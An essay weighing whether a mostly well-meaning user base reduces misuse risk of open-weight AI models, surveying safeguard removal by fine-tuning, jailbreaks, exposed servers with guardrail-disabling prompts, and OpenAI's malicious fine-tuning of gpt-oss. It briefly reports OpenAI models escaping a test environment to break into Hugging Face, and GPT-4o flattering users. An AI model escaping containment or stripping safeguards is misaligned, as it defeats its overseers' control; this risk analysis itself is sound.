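# Does a mostly well-meaning user base lower the misuse risk of openly released AI models?

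## Open-weight models and the people who use them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers controlled by its developer or the developer's partners. People can use it only through a service whose operator can filter requests, monitor use and cut customers off. Part of the long-running dispute over whether companies should release the weights of capable models concerns the users. Defenders of release often argue that nearly everyone who downloads a model means well, and that this majority outweighs the few who do not. Critics answer that a few people can do most of the harm.

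The weights of a language model are numbers, hundreds of billions of them in the largest models. A fairly short program combines them with numbers that represent the user's text to calculate a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Training adjusts the weights until those predictions are good. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained model, however, is a set of files, which take up about 1.3 terabytes for DeepSeek's V3, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). Anyone who copies those files has the model without having paid for the training.

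Someone can download a model's files without being able to run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running the largest Llama 3.1 model at home takes at least eight data-centre chips, which cost about $200,000, not including the servers. Most people who want a model of that size rent the hardware or pay a hosting company. Some small models, however, run on a personal computer.

Access to AI models ranges from closed to open. Some developers offer only a chat application. Others let programmers send requests through an API, a connection between pieces of software, and a few let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) without giving them the weights. An open-weight model is not necessarily "open source", since developers who publish weights often keep the training data and code to themselves. The weights are the part that matters for misuse. With them, a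 hospital can process patient records without sending them to another company, and a university can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect, but a fraudster has the same freedom to run and adapt the model.

### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

Developers of closed models train them to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, watch for patterns of abuse and ban accounts. Most of these safeguards no longer apply once someone downloads a model. A filter is a separate program, so a person who runs the model at home can leave it off. Refusal training is part of the weights, but further training can undo it. *Public Safety*, a 2024 analysis by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model for less than $200. Safeguards on newer models have not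 held up much better. Researchers tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026).

Closed models can be misused too, through jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The developer of a closed model can at least notice a jailbreak and fix it, but patches cannot permanently protect an open model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make undoing them onerous. The more promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge for anyone to unlock. Bengio and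 colleagues reported that this can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times as well as defences added afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge.

The loss of monitoring matters at least as much. A company that serves a model through an API can check who its customers are, limit how fast they send requests and block those who abuse it. Nobody can do this for a model on a private machine. As the NTIA analysis noted, outsiders may not even learn that someone has altered a model unless that person uploads the altered version. Many people use open models through hosting companies, which could in principle monitor them, but a user who wants to avoid monitoring can run the model on a private machine instead.

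Developers also cannot take back an open release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month, which OpenAI cannot roll back. OpenAI could stop distributing it, and hosting sites could delete it, but existing copies would still work. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless considered deletion a significant barrier to casual malicious users, who may not know where else to look. However, motivated people can find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere.

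Irreversibility also changes what a developer has to know about the users. A company that runs a closed model can guess who will use it and adjust if the guess is wrong, but one that publishes weights has to guess in advance about everyone who will ever obtain them, including people who become interested only when computers get cheaper or fine-tuning tools improve.

### Malicious share, malicious number and the tail

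A malicious user here means someone who uses a model intending to harm others. Everyone else is a well-meaning user, including people who are careless or curious and those who want fiction that a commercial chatbot would decline to write. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that many well-meaning users will never alter a model's safeguards, because they lack the skill or have no reason to, but they worried about highly motivated malicious users.

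The share of users who are malicious can fall while the number of malicious users rises. If a model has ten thousand users and one in a hundred is malicious, it has a hundred malicious users. A more popular model with ten million users, of whom only one in ten thousand is malicious, has a thousand, which is ten times as many even though the share is a hundred times smaller. The claim that users are overwhelmingly decent is about the share, but police who have to deal with the malicious users will care about the number.

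Even the number of malicious users is an incomplete measure of risk, because they can differ greatly in how much harm they do. Most of that thousand might send a few clumsy scam messages and give up, while one of them does more damage than all the others together. If much of the harm comes from the tail, meaning the few people or events at the extreme of a distribution, then even an accurate count of malicious users is a poor guide to the total harm.

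### What is known about who uses open models

Download counts are the most visible statistic on open-weight models, but they are a poor measure of how many people use them and don't record what those people intend. One enthusiast may download a dozen models in a week and run two of them. Automated software may fetch the same files repeatedly. A company may download a model once and serve it to a million customers. Three million downloads a month could therefore mean far fewer than three million users or far more. Use on private machines leaves no public trace. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) described the evidence on what people do with altered open models as anecdotal, since the models run locally and their developers cannot see the requests.

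The remaining evidence is indirect, and the largest source is OpenRouter, a company that passes requests from users and software developers to hundreds of open and closed models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. By late 2025, open-weight models were handling about a third of the traffic. Roleplay, a category that includes interactive stories, character chat and adult material, made up about 52% of the open-model tokens, and programming made up another 15 to 20%. Translation, factual questions and education had smaller shares.

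These users may well be mostly harmless, but the study's method could not have shown much else. Aubakirova and colleagues never saw the text of any request. They used labels that an automatic classifier had attached to about 0.25% of prompts, drawn from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The classifier read at most the first thousand characters and sorted by subject, with no category for harm, so a request for malicious code would presumably be labelled as programming and a fraudulent letter as business writing. Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model for a given purpose, since one devoted roleplayer can generate more tokens than a hundred occasional users. The data also exclude people who run models on their own hardware, a gap the researchers acknowledged for small models in particular. Several of the researchers work for OpenRouter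 and others for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and both companies have an interest in the subject, but the lack of a harm category is a bigger problem than these affiliations.

The best account of why people run models themselves comes from r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum on the subject. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected some 730,000 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort the posts by topic, and then closely read 134 posts and 2,270 comments. Members wanted privacy, and one needed a local model to protect the records of therapy patients. They also wanted a system that a company's update could not change overnight. Some wanted to save money. One member estimated that processing eight billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, against $400 from the cheapest online provider. Many were tired of refusals,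 and one compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". They used "uncensored" models for horror stories and erotic roleplay.

These ordinary reasons count against treating the removal of safeguards as a sign of bad intent. But they come from people who chose to explain themselves in public, which someone running a fraud has no reason to do. Lee and colleagues also found that members saw little risk in misuse because they believed there would always be bad actors, whether or not open models existed. That argument is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do, and it includes no estimate of how many bad actors there are.

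The closest thing to a measurement of the harmful share comes from a survey of servers running Ollama, a popular program for open models. By default, only the machine Ollama runs on can reach it, but changing one setting exposes it to the whole internet. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned for exposed machines over 293 days, and SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reported a cumulative total of 175,108 in 130 countries. More than a third of these appeared only once, and a single day's scan in Censys' *Ollama Drama* found about 21,100.

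The researchers could read the system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before any conversation, on roughly a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of those prompts could potentially enable harmful activity, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026). SentinelOne also counted at least 201 machines with standard prompts that explicitly switched off safety guardrails, little more than one in a thousand of the total. That count is a minimum because most prompts were hidden. The gap between the two figures shows how much depends on the definition used. "Could potentially enable" is broad, and the forum discussions suggest that someone who switches off the guardrails may be a novelist.

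It is also unclear which way the sample is biased. Careful criminals would probably hide their servers, so the scan may miss the worst operators. But strangers can use an exposed machine without its owner's knowledge, so a machine with a well-meaning owner may have malicious users. SentinelOne warned that attackers could run spam or phishing through such a machine while the owner paid for the electricity. The survey counted machines and instructions, and neither count can be converted into a number of people.

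*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports a much higher figure for a much narrower group. Researchers identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used language models without their safeguards, and classed 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious. This figure also counts software rather than users, and one popular novel-writing tool could have more users than all the malicious applications combined, or fewer.

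Closed providers can measure misuse more easily, because they can see requests and compare the accounts they ban with the accounts they serve. SentinelOne noted that several have reported criminal and state-backed groups using their services for spam, phishing and intrusion. But a misuse rate from a closed service would not carry over to open models, because it would cover only the abuse that the provider caught among people willing to be watched. Someone who expects a refusal or a ban has a reason to move to an open model. However, members of r/LocalLLaMA complained that local models were hard to set up and lagged far behind commercial ones, so an unskilled or impatient offender may well stay with a commercial chatbot.

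So "mostly well-meaning" is an assumption that nobody has measured. It is a safe assumption if it means only that more than half of users are well-meaning. Nothing in these studies suggests that malicious users come anywhere near half of the total, and the visible traffic consists largely of stories and code. But the description fits very different numbers of malicious users. Among ten million users, one in twenty would be half a million people, and one in a million would be ten.

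## The case that a well-meaning majority makes release safer

Many defenders of open release think the exact number of malicious users matters little as long as well-meaning users far outnumber them. In an online discussion of catastrophic risks, one participant asked whether a bad actor could wipe out everyone by altering a single sophisticated open language model. Another answered that, as with every tool, the vast majority would use such models for good, and some would use them to defend against those who don't. This participant argued that "the good majority will easily outweigh the bad minority", because for every person who asks an open model to destroy the world, thousands will ask how to defend against specific harms.

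Besides the number of well-meaning users, that answer relied on the writer's view that language models mostly repackage their training data, so they raise a beginner to ordinary competence without giving anyone a new weapon. Models also answer narrow questions better than broad ones, which would help someone who wants to protect a water plant more than someone who wants to end civilisation. And if the most dangerous actors have the resources to get a model anyway, a ban would mainly keep it from everyone else.

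The claim about repackaging is less convincing now than when it was made. The writer supported it by pointing out that no model could yet replace a junior software engineer, but in July 2026 Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the company Hugging Face through a previously unknown software flaw. The point about narrow questions is also weaker than it looks, because an attacker can break a large plan into small questions, though the attacker must know enough to choose the right ones.

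### Who makes the argument

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar case at the United Nations in June 2026. According to a UN transcript, he said that security depends on whether the good guys are "faster, smarter, better, more numerous than the bad guys", and that they certainly are. He argued that systems that find weaknesses in software contain "their own antidotes", because anyone who owns one can use it to fix their own software. He thought that a recipe for a biological weapon was relatively easy to get, but that the weapon was incredibly hard to build, particularly for someone who wants to survive. He saw a greater danger in a handful of American and Chinese companies coming to filter everyone's information. He compared limiting access to AI on security grounds with limiting the printing press in the 15th century, and called it "medieval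 obscurantism".

Only one of LeCun's four adjectives, "more numerous", follows from having a well-meaning majority, and he offered no evidence for the other three. He also has projects in this area. His company, AMI Labs, is developing a different kind of AI from language models, and Project Tapestry is a joint effort to train a shared open model. But he held this opinion before either project began. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he argued in weekly meetings of Meta's leadership for releasing Llama 2.

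A month after the speech, a group of companies also argued for open weights in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Its first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and the security company CrowdStrike. They conceded that developers lose control of the weights they release, but wrote that in a world where attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". They also warned that a few closed models would be single points of failure and might break in ways outsiders could not detect, whereas many teams could examine an open model and repair its flaws.

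According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft coordinated the letter, which was evidently meant to discourage the US government from restricting open models. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Axios observed that a company's business model can help predict its position. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to closed models and stands to lose if free ones replace them. OpenAI and Google signed even though they also sell mostly closed models, but the letter did not commit signatories to releasing anything. The number of signatories is therefore poor evidence about safety, since a chip maker would want open models to succeed whether or not they helped defenders.

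The fullest statement of the view came three years earlier, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), a response to a proposal to license the developers of the most capable models. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, granted that some people would use open models to hurt others or enrich themselves, but wrote that "most people are not Bad Guys" and that most would use the models "to create, and to protect". Howard asked readers to imagine the world's best academics in computer security and biological weapons all working with full access to AI and sharing their results, and then to consider whether they would feel safer if only a few people at one company had that access.

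### Four claims in one argument

Emad Mostaque made much of the optimistic case in 2022, when his company, Stability AI, was about to release the image model Stable Diffusion. The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022) quoted him as saying that a percentage of people are "simply unpleasant and weird", that many AI enthusiasts were wrong not to trust society, that the net benefit would be immensely positive, and that "as billions use this tech harms will be negated". These are separate claims. The majority argument usually contains four, and someone can accept one while rejecting the rest.

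The claim that benefits exceed harms can be true even when the harms are large, as with cars, which are worth having even though they kill people. For the claim to hold, users must get something from an open model that they could not get from a closed service, and there must be a common scale for comparing, say, cheaper software with a stranger's lost savings. The people who gain are often not the people who get hurt, so a favourable total may be little comfort to the victims. A release could also easily do more good than harm while making misuse more common.

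The claim that well-meaning users build defences is stronger, because on this view their work reduces the harm itself. It holds only if some of them work on defence, and most probably don't, given how much of the visible traffic is stories and ordinary programming. Those who do must need an open model for that work, and their defences must reach the people under attack in time. LeCun's antidote, for example, protects an organisation only if somebody there runs the model on its systems and repairs what it finds.

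Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, attacked this claim in a reply to the letter three days later. Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denied that the company had ever sought to ban open weights. But Amodei thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and worried most about biology. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing a defence would take years even in the best case. If that is right, having a thousand well-meaning users for every attacker would not help much. Amodei wanted testing before release to settle such questions. LeCun would presumably answer that building the weapon is the hard part. That disagreement is about biology and has little to do with how many users mean well.

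Decent users might also keep the others in check by reporting abuse or making it disreputable. Prominent defenders of open release rarely make this argument explicitly, but Howard's preference for punishing harmful uses over restricting the tool needs something like it, since somebody has to notice the harmful use. Somebody else has to be able to act on the report, and disapproval works only on offenders who care about it. All of this can happen on a shared website, but it is much less likely when a person runs a model alone at home. The letter's signatories meant a different sort of report, from researchers who find flaws in the model. Such reports can improve the next version, but a malicious user can keep the old one.

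The remaining claim is that a low share of malicious users makes the risk low, even if well-meaning users do nothing to help. This requires that the number of malicious users also be small, and that no single one can do very much damage. The first requirement would be hard to meet with Mostaque's billions of users, because even a small share of billions can be many people. The online commenter's ratio of thousands to one doesn't support this claim either, because it matters only if the thousands produce something that stops the one.

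The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about defences. If that claim is true, each new user on average adds a little to everyone's protection, and a popular model is safer than an obscure one. Otherwise, popularity affects safety mainly by adding malicious users.

### Encyclopedias, schools and the printing press

The commenter also pointed out that encyclopedias, public education and the internet all make bad people more capable, yet almost everyone thinks they are obviously worth having. The commenter asked why language models should be different.

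An encyclopedia gives the same article to a chemist and a poisoner and can't help either of them correct mistakes, while a model can answer follow-up questions, find the error in a failed attempt and write code that runs. In the UN speech, LeCun replied that models almost never provide information that a textbook or library lacks and only make it quicker and easier to reach. He allowed an exception for coding and mathematics, where models can invent things, but coding is the skill a hacker needs. In *When Gatekeepers Panic*, the blogger amdatalakehouse replies that encyclopedias have carried practical skill as well. The 18th-century French *Encyclopédie* printed plates of trade techniques that the guilds had controlled through apprenticeship. This is a fair point about know-how, but the guilds were protecting their incomes, and nobody feared that the techniques would be used for mass killing.

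Public education takes years, and teachers and classmates may notice when something is wrong, whereas someone can gain a skill from a model in an afternoon. Howard would see an old prejudice in this objection. Opponents of the Enlightenment also thought people too wicked to be free, and in Howard's view the results proved them wrong. Howard added that sociologists have documented "elite panic", in which elites expect ordinary people to behave badly in disasters. These are good answers to someone who distrusts people in general, but they don't address a critic who trusts nearly everyone and worries about a handful. In Howard's other example, voting, the majority can outvote a few malicious people, but other users have no similar way to overrule someone running a downloaded model.

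The internet is a better comparison because it did bring crime. At the VivaTech trade fair in 2026, French Tech Journal reported, LeCun dismissed doomsday scenarios by saying that email had brought spam and scams and that people had fixed those too. "Fixed" overstates it, because email providers only contained spam. They did so partly by closing accounts, a control that developers lose when they release weights. But providers also filter incoming mail, and they can discard a fraudulent message without knowing which model wrote it. Defenders of release can reasonably expect this kind of filtering to work wherever a harm has to pass through a channel that somebody guards.

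LeCun's favourite analogy is the printing press. He told the VivaTech audience that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire tried to resist it, but it still brought mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism. However, the analogy starts from a technology that turned out well. Someone who started from dangerous pathogens would reach the opposite conclusion, since laboratories restrict access to them even though nearly all microbiologists mean well. Howard's answer was to secure the dangerous equipment and leave the general-purpose tool unrestricted. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, he argued, securing every such printer would be a big job, but a smaller and less invasive one than restricting all the world's computers. That seems right for harms that depend on special equipment, but an attack on a computer network needs only another computer.

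The letter's signatories compared open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and which any programmer can inspect for flaws. Weights are much harder to inspect, because nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code. The signatories emphasised testing instead, and outsiders can test an open model more freely than one behind a company's service.

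### The danger of restricting access

Defenders of release also argue that restricting it would be worse. Howard reasoned that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A government that insists on a guarantee must keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company would still have the full model, which would give them an enormous advantage if AI becomes extremely powerful. Others who wanted the same advantage would train their own model, at a cost Howard put at about $100 million in 2023, or get one by bribery, blackmail or theft. The rich and the unscrupulous would then have powerful AI, and the public would have nothing comparable to defend itself with.

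Restriction keeps out the people who obey rules. As Scott Alexander put it in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". Restriction could well raise the share of malicious users among people with full access to a model, but it could also reduce their number. A hundred thieves with a stolen model would include a larger share of malicious users than ten million downloaders, yet they might still do less damage in total.

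Other versions of the argument concern political power more than crime. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considered preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models (*Media Monitor*, 2026). *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) warns that a licensing regime would give AI companies even more influence over policy. In an essay that accompanied a launch of open models, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*). *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes open-weight models as the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism.

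Publishing weights may spread power less than these writers hope. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who introduced LeCun, warned the audience that "access is not the same as capability", because countries also need skills and computing power. Alexander put the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones, and noted that people with an open model can use it but cannot improve on it as a leading company could. Amodei said the most dangerous model might be one that an authoritarian government trains in secret, which no policy on open weights would affect. Even so, a hospital or tax authority may be better off with an older model it controls than with a better one that a supplier can withdraw. Sergio Gago of the software company Cloudera made this point to the same audience, saying that institutions that think they have bought a capability may find they only rented permission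 to use it.

However, a fraudster with a downloaded model is just as dangerous when a hospital has one too. If the argument about power is right, it is a reason to tolerate some misuse, but people still have to decide how much.

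## The case that a few malicious users decide the risk

Critics of open release argue that, even if nearly all users mean well, one attacker could do more damage with some capabilities than all the other users could prevent or make up for. If that is right, a developer learns little from the share of users who mean well, and should ask whether the release would let even one person do that much damage.

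### Easy nukes

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes this argument about technology in general. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have such weapons. Bostrom imagined a world where anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In this world the physicist Leo Szilard, who in reality thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers the method and tries to keep it secret. He fails because other physicists are bound to find it too, and governments can't get rid of all the glass, metal and batteries. Many cities are then destroyed by extortionists, nihilists, people who want revenge and people who just want to see what happens.

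The malicious users who decide the risk can be very rare. Bostrom called people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual", and thought it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. That would be more than 8,000 people worldwide, though he gave no data for the figure.

A large enough group is likely to include someone malicious even if almost everyone in it is harmless. If each person independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being malicious, a group of *n* people contains at least one malicious person with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*n*. That is about 1% for ten thousand people, 63% for a million and more than 99.99% for ten million. Halving the one-in-a-million rate would lower the last figure only to 99.3%.

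Bostrom made a related point about attempts to make people less destructive. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with some future technology. It might be one, or one in each of several hundred cities. Bostrom suggested treating every order of magnitude as roughly equally likely, so that the number needed is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000. On that assumption, reducing the number of willing attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 helps only if the number needed lies between those two figures, which accounts for about 8% of the cases in which 8,000 would have been enough. Bostrom himself estimated that halving the number of willing attackers might cut this kind of risk by 5 or 10%. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied by proposing deradicalisation to reduce that number, but on these assumptions this would have to be extraordinarily successful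 to help much. Fraud is different, because half as many equally active fraudsters would do about half the harm.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at stopping individuals and at cooperating with each other. By devastation he meant harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of world output for more than a decade. He considered the hypothesis an open question but thought nobody should be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology was moving towards easy nukes and warned against relying too much on governance.

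### From glass and batteries to model weights

A language model can't supply uranium or grow a virus, so it resembles Bostrom's sheets of glass only if a lack of knowledge or skill is the main thing that stops people from causing mass deaths. If the main obstacle is equipment or materials, publishing a model changes the risk much less.

For biology, Bostrom recommended something similar to a closed AI model. He suggested that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine. Howard also wanted to secure these machines, but as an alternative to restricting AI.

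In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei applied similar reasoning to model weights, though he ranked misuse second among his worries, after authoritarian governments building the most powerful AI. He wrote that open models may be riskier than closed ones because they are hard to safeguard or monitor and impossible to withdraw. US officials were reportedly considering whether to ban American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei thought a ban would do nothing about misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

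That remark also counts against the majority argument. A ban on business use would raise the malicious share of users by removing many well-meaning ones, but the number of attackers would stay the same.

Amodei wanted mandatory pre-release testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks. It would apply to open and closed models from every country, but would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He wrote that testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. This follows from the argument that a few malicious users decide the risk, because they need only one developer who skips the tests.

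Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's products, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). This increased Anthropic's commercial interest in the matter. Amodei acknowledged that some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. He agreed that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

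Amodei's denial is about bans, and Anthropic could benefit from the policies he does support. He wants to keep powerful chips out of China and stop industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Both measures would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Compulsory testing would also be harder on open developers, who would have to retrain a model that failed or keep its weights private, while a company with a closed model could add filters and check its customers.

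However, a company with nearly the opposite interest has accepted much of the same reasoning. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, worked with the safety organisation Concordia AI on a guide to managing the risks, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude there that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

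### Which attacker to plan for

A company designing a public chatbot can sensibly start with the typical customer, but Tse and colleagues argue that a developer who publishes weights has to assess their "upper envelope", the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of them by fine-tuning. Potential users range from ordinary people who rely on ready-made tools, to skilled developers who can fine-tune a model on a single machine, to professional teams that can rework it thoroughly, to a few actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. The largest models are expensive to run and modify, but the less-resourced groups still matter because a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A developer who counts only the people able to remove safeguards will therefore underestimate how many can use the model without them.

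Bengio and colleagues similarly concluded that the tests developers use for closed models are not enough for open ones. Developers should also test what happens when somebody fine-tunes the model to do harm. Attackers may even look for weaknesses in closed models by testing attacks on a similar open model, where the closed models' operators can't see their attempts.

Developers still have to decide how capable an attacker to assume, and many have been vague about it. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a paper written for a master's degree at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) compared the safety policies of twelve leading developers. The start-up Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without explaining the terms, and Cohere,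 Naver and Nvidia did not describe a specific attacker. Zhang proposed that developers rate each imagined attacker on six attributes before they test a model, and gave a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology as one worked example.

| Attribute | Level | What it means for this attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | 2 of 5 | Can run and control a model independently |
| Prior domain knowledge | 3 of 5 | Has some specific expertise and can plan an approach |
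| Organisational capacity | 1 of 5 | Works alone |
| Operational infrastructure | 2 of 4 | Has access to a shared university laboratory |
| Financial capacity | 1 of 5 | Has less than $1,000 |
| Time horizon | 4 of 5 | Keeps at it for one to six months |

This person already knows a good deal of biology, so a model that recites facts would add little. It could help more by planning the work and getting around practical obstacles. Zhang therefore suggested testing models on long planning tasks, with trained biologists as the participants. A quiz given to second-year undergraduates would not measure that kind of help.

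The profile isn't entirely consistent. It puts the attacker at the second level of technical sophistication, where a person can run a model independently, but Zhang describes someone with little experience beyond consumer chatbots. This matters for open weights because a person who can run a model could use one without safeguards at home, while someone with so little experience would have to learn how or find a website that hosts one. Neither could fine-tune the model, which Zhang puts at the fourth level, but they wouldn't need to if someone else had already published an altered copy.

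A release makes the most difference to people who are close to being able to do something terrible but lack what the model provides, so the most capable attackers are not necessarily the main concern. Zhang observes that a real expert needs only marginal help, and a government with its own weapons laboratories would presumably not change its plans because of a free download. Funding is one guide to which attackers are plausible. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in Zhang's classification, but the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in today's money on making the nerve agent sarin. These profiles are useful for designing a test but much less useful for estimating the probability of an attack, because they don't show how many people, such as radicalised microbiologists, fit them.

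### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI applied this reasoning before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Other developers had usually reported how often an open model refused unsafe requests. This helps assess the version that well-meaning users download, but not what an attacker could turn it into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. Their imagined attacker had technical expertise, could collect specialist data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. The last condition makes sense because someone who could train such a model would gain little from the release.

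They first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the answers the trainer wants, in this case compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, they then trained the model to search the web as it worked and gave it specialist training material, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find mistakes that another model had inserted. For cybersecurity, they gave it a command line and 264 hacking puzzles, mostly from competitions.

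Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology also with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which a model reaches in biology when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On a set of outside tests, the two were about equal. The altered model was generally a little better than the other open models, but it fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. The hacking practice achieved very little, and the altered model stayed below o3. Neither could complete any exercise on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount to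 what people could do in biology without significantly advancing the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This procedure does not depend on the share of well-meaning users. Its results would have been the same whether OpenAI had expected one malicious user or a thousand, which is appropriate for a harm that one person could cause.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, since the researchers did not give those models the same training. It is harder to tell how dangerous gpt-oss could become in absolute terms. The training sets were fairly small, and most of the biology tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. An attacker might also train the model on some of the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. The researchers were limited to the methods of 2025, and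 the weights will still be available when better methods exist. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued. They also warned that a series of releases could reach that level through steps too small to cause concern.

### Cars, textbooks and the burden of proof

Someone might object that if one malicious user were enough to rule out a technology, we would have to give up almost every technology. Among millions of drivers, a few will run people over on purpose. Poisoners can read chemistry textbooks, and kidnappers use telephones.

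Bostrom's argument avoids this because it depends on both how easy it is to cause an incident and how much harm each one does. He compared two inventions that would each take five semi-skilled people a year to use. If the result is one bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubted that this would count as a vulnerability of civilisation. If the result is a germ that could kill billions after a single release, he thought civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Even the most murderous driver in a country can't do enough damage to outweigh what driving is worth to everyone else.

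The difference is greater because open weights have "no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) put it in *Beyond the Binary*. A carmaker can recall a faulty car, and a government can lower the speed limit on dangerous roads, but a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Irreversibility alone isn't enough reason to withhold something, since nobody can recall every copy of a chemistry textbook either. It matters when the possible harm is also severe, because the developer can't wait for the first disaster and then correct the mistake.

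After such a mistake, the remaining remedies could be much more intrusive than withholding a model. Bostrom thought that if a technology let almost anybody cause mass destruction, governments would have to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who started preparing an attack. He imagined everyone wearing a collar with cameras and microphones, and said little about the drawbacks because he thought they were well known. People who oppose restrictions on AI because they fear concentrated power should dislike this surveillance even more than the restrictions.

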